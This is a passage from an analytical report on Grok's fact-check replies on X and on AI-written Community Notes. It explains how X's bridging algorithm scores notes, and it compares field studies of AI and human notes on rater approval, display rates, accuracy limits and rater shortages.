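Grok's verdicts are public, but few people see most of them. Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. About 80% of the questions were replies in an existing conversation, where a casual reader would seldom scroll down to see them. X displays a Community Note directly under the post, so one note can reach far more people than a typical answer from Grok.

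People who do see Grok's answers tend not to respond to them. Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's replies received 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than those people wrote in the same conversations. Readers may have ignored the answers, or the answers may have settled the matter. The airport video doesn't fit the second explanation very well. After Grok told the man who posted it that it was probably fake, others tagged the bot another 353 times to ask for its view.

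Bobek and colleagues also report that 76.8% of users asked Grok only once, and conclude that many people try it but use it little. The 76.8% figure is probably too high. Their 169,137 exchanges cover nearly three months, while DFRLab counted about 450,000 posts by Grok in four days. Even allowing for heavier use during a war, the sample must have missed most of Grok's replies, so someone who asked ten times could easily appear in it only once. The study also began on the day X introduced the feature, when many people would have been trying it out.

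None of these records shows whether an answer changed anyone's mind. Wack and Warren did not observe whether users accepted the verdicts, and Bobek and colleagues did not measure trust. A thank-you or a like may come from someone who already agreed with the answer. In the survey experiment by Renault and colleagues, fact-checks from both bots changed participants' beliefs, but the researchers decided who saw them. On X, the person asking may want evidence to use against the poster, or may choose Grok because they expect it to agree with them.

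Watching what people do afterwards wouldn't fully solve the problem. If users who asked Grok about a false post were less likely to repost it than users who hadn't, Grok's answer might be the reason, but people who check whether a post is true may have been less likely to repost it anyway.

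## Fact-checks written by AI and approved by raters from both sides

If people discount a chatbot because of its supposed politics, a company can try to convince them that it is neutral. With Community Notes, readers only have to trust the raters from opposing sides who approved a note, not whoever wrote it. AI programs now write some of the notes, and X tells raters which ones.

A Republican who suspects the AI of leaning left can still find some reassurance in right-leaning raters' approval of its note. Their approval is most informative when the note contradicts a Republican claim, because right-leaning raters tend to favor such claims.

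### How X scores a note

In a simple majority vote, the larger or more active side could get any note it liked displayed. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, described a scoring method meant to prevent this. Raters mark a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and a program tries to predict every rating from four terms:

predicted rating = general level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

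The general level is how readily people rate notes as helpful overall. A rater who approves of nearly everything has high leniency, so their approval adds little to a note's score. The rater's viewpoint and the note's viewpoint can each be positive or negative, and the predicted rating goes up if their signs match and down if they differ. The note's helpfulness, which statisticians call its intercept, is the support that the other terms can't explain.

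The program finds the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, without being given any data on who is a Democrat or a Republican. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that a viewpoint is therefore whatever best accounts for differences in how people vote. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the core version of the program marks a note as helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

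Suppose the general level is 0.5, every rater has a leniency of 0, and viewpoint is −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters. The table shows the numbers that fit three notes.

| Note | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Note's viewpoint | Note's intercept | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by the left only | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | No |
| Liked by everyone on the left and half of the right | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | No |
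| Liked by both sides | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

For the first note, the prediction for a left-leaning rater is 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1, and for a right-leaning rater it is 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0. The viewpoints explain all of the disagreement, so the intercept is zero. It would still be zero if 90 people on the left and ten on the right had rated the note, even though 90% of the raters would have called it helpful. In this example, if everyone on one side approves of a note, X displays it only if at least 80% of the other side also approves.

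The real program also pulls its estimates towards zero, and it pulls intercepts harder than viewpoints, so it tends to attribute a note's support to partisanship when partisanship can explain it. A note with few ratings also tends to score low, because there isn't enough data to overcome the pull.

### A field test on X

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to include sources from the left, centre and right. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one in fewer than 280 characters. It skipped 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone and another 6.9% for lack of evidence.

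The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts. In all, 42,521 people gave 108,169 ratings. Li and Bakker grouped the raters by the viewpoint score X's program had estimated for them, which closely tracks political leaning. The table shows the average share of each group's ratings that were favourable or unfavourable.

| Raters | AI notes: helpful | Human notes: helpful | AI notes: not helpful | Human notes: not helpful |
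|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 7.6% | 18.4% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 23.7% | 28.6% |

Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all preferred the AI notes, even though X had labelled them as AI-written. But the AI notes' advantage was only about half as large among right-leaning raters as among left-leaning ones. The two sides approved of human notes almost equally, but left-leaning raters' approval of AI notes was more than six points higher. When Li and Bakker also adjusted for differences between individual raters and notes, the AI notes' advantage on the 0-to-1 rating scale was about 0.10 among left-leaning and neutral raters and only 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

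Raters from both sides approved of the AI notes, but the partisan difference remained. One possible reason for the difference is that the AI cited Reuters, the BBC and Snopes several times as often as volunteers did, and many conservatives distrust such sources. The experiment can't separate the effect of that distrust from suspicion of AI itself.

The AI notes' overall advantage was also modest when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. Raters gave both notes the same rating in 71.0% of these comparisons, rated the AI note higher in 15.8%, and rated the human note higher in 13.2%.

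X displayed only 13.1% of the AI's notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones, even though the AI's notes had better ratings. Timing explains much of the gap. Volunteers can write about any post at once, but X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. The AI's notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 27.9% of the AI's and 27.0% of the volunteers'.

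### The R Street analysis

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a report for the American think tank R Street Institute, covers a much larger set of 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including 31,464 by 24 AI accounts. In the table, critical ratings are those for which raters could say what was wrong with a note.

| | Li and Bakker: AI | Li and Bakker: human | Purnell: AI | Purnell: human |
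|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed on X | 13.1% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Critical ratings that called the note unnecessary | 36.6% | 25.7% | 50.6% | 42.4% |
| Critical ratings that called the note argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% | 21.2% | 33.3% |

In both studies, raters rejected AI notes less often and found them less biased, but more often considered them unnecessary. AI writers sometimes correct jokes; Purnell describes an AI writer that accurately identified the origin of a meme character but did not recognize the post as a pop-culture joke.

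The studies reach opposite results on display rates because they compare different posts. Purnell counted every human note on X, including the 17.6% that said a post was not misleading, which X doesn't display. Excluding those notes would raise the human rate only to about 11%. The choice of posts seems to matter more. On the posts that Li and Bakker's AI also wrote about, X displayed 18.0% of human notes, twice the human average in Purnell's data and the same as Purnell's rate for AI. Most of the AI writers' apparent lead may therefore come from working on posts where any decent note has a good chance of being displayed.

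The same caution applies to political notes. Purnell found that X displayed 15.8% of those written by AI and 5.7% of those written by volunteers. Purnell also reports that 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes "succeeded", but these rates count only notes with a final verdict. They exclude notes that X held back because their support came mainly from one side, which are the failures that matter most for perceived alignment.

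### Approval by both sides doesn't make a note true

Wojcik and colleagues recognised from the start that large groups of people might rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe. The scoring removes errors that only one side likes, but not those that both sides share, such as a flattering myth about their own country. X also represents each person's viewpoint as a single number, as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes, so the scoring may miss disagreements that don't follow the main political division.

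Some evidence suggests that approved notes are usually accurate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a study by Allen and colleagues that found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. But people wrote those notes, and the subject had plenty of good sources. Li and Bakker measured how raters judged the AI's notes and did not independently check their accuracy.

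Raters catch some of the AI's mistakes, but a draft that is never approved can still spread false claims. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes raters blocking a draft that called President Trump a "private citizen" during his second term. In another case, an AI wrote that an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston in October 2025 was from 2017. X never approved that note, but people with access to the draft shared screenshots of it, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted.

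The opposite failure is probably more common in politics. If one party's supporters firmly believe that an election was stolen, the program may treat an accurate note saying otherwise like the first note in the worked example. A chatbot can at least give the accurate answer even when it is unpopular. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, supports Community Notes but warns that consensus has its limits.

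Training AI writers to win approval could make both problems worse. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for X's parent company, describe the company's own AI writer. One of its models learned from data on which notes people found helpful, and other models discard drafts that raters seem unlikely to approve. This encourages neutral wording and good sources, but it also discourages true corrections that one side will resent.

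### Notes that arrive late or never

Most notes never reach readers. In Purnell's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes were still waiting for more ratings or for support from the other side. Those that did get a verdict waited a median of about six hours, whether an AI or a person had written them. The delay matters because notes appear to reduce sharing. Miller and colleagues cite research by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

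AI has sped up the writing of notes. In June 2026, X's own AI writer was first on 60% of the posts where both it and another writer had written a note. The number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86.0% since X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. But people still have to rate the notes, and producing more drafts doesn't increase the number of raters.

Purnell estimates that X could display another 6,193 AI notes if raters evaluated 7,040 neglected ones. This assumes the neglected notes are as good as the ones people chose to rate, which seems optimistic. Raters may have ignored many of them because the posts were obscure or didn't need a note. To save raters' time, X's writer deletes its own weak notes, sometimes after only three ratings. In June, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and received 22% of the ratings.

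Coverage of election claims was still poor in the autumn. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that two weeks before the midterms, NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false claims about them that it examined. X's AI writer had been producing more than half of all displayed notes since at least June, so a larger supply of drafts had not solved the problem.

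### Volunteers and the owner of the AI

Indicator argues that AI writers are replacing the community that Community Notes was supposed to empower, and giving its influence to the few people who run them. Purnell disagrees, because volunteers wrote a fairly steady 60,000 to 70,000 notes a month between September 2025 and February 2026, while AI writers went from 93 notes a month to 8,109. The number of active authors was already shrinking in 2025, when AI writers were new and produced little. These figures are somewhat reassuring about the early months, but they end before X's own AI writer reached its June output.

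Miller and colleagues report that 42% of posts with a displayed note in June had no human-written note. They infer that volunteers saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it, but some may have stopped looking or never noticed the post. Another 30% had only human-written notes, so many posts would go without a note if volunteers left. Similarly, Li and Bakker found that volunteers later wrote notes on 45% of the posts where their AI lacked the evidence to write one.

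The growth of X's own writer also raises the problem of perceived alignment again. DiResta reports that X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. Grok models write these notes, so a Democrat who distrusts Grok because of Elon Musk may distrust the notes too. Raters still decide which notes appear, and X has published the writer's code and the scoring program, so outsiders can check how they work.

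But raters can judge only the drafts they see, and the scoring doesn't account for posts that nobody wrote about. If an AI wrote fair notes about one party's falsehoods and ignored the other's, both sides might approve every note, but the overall result would still be slanted. X's AI writer picks posts largely by how many users ask for a note and how likely a note is to succeed, which could create an imbalance that nobody at X intended.

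### Raters who consult a chatbot

The value of cross-party approval depends on raters judging notes for themselves. If a left-leaning and a right-leaning rater both ask Grok whether a note written by Grok is correct, their agreement is very little evidence that it is. A false note could then get the same scores as the third note in the worked example.

Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Some volunteers do rely on Grok when writing notes, since 2.6% of the human-written notes in Li and Bakker's sample cited one of its posts. Grok in turn cites Community Notes, as it did with the fake airport video, so an error could pass from one to the other and appear to have two sources. Researchers have also proposed AI tools to help raters, which could make ratings better informed but less independent.

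Raters can use different chatbots, however. Republicans on X favour Grok and Democrats favour Perplexity, and the two chatbots often disagree. Raters can also check a note's links without asking an AI. Purnell found that every AI note included at least one link, compared with 87.8% of human notes.

### What a chatbot can do that a note can't

Grok quickly answers nearly everyone who asks, but someone who wants a Community Note usually doesn't get one. X also gives AI writers no way to submit notes confirming that a post is accurate.

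Using approved notes also means losing dialogue, because a note can't respond to each reader's own reasons the way the chatbots in the dialogue experiments did. If a chatbot adapted the note to each reader, it would be writing text that no rater had seen.

X's Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, come closest to a conversation. Grok writes a draft, raters suggest changes, and Grok revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* that this feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when raters challenged the draft's main claim. But X displayed only 1.8% of the collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones over the same period.

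The main obstacle was again a shortage of raters. Half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters, and only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. Some refused on principle, and 4.8% of the suggestions objected to using AI at all. Those who took part were mostly experienced contributors with more polarised voting records than other raters. Readers who doubt the post, and who might learn most from arguing about it, usually take no part in the exchange.
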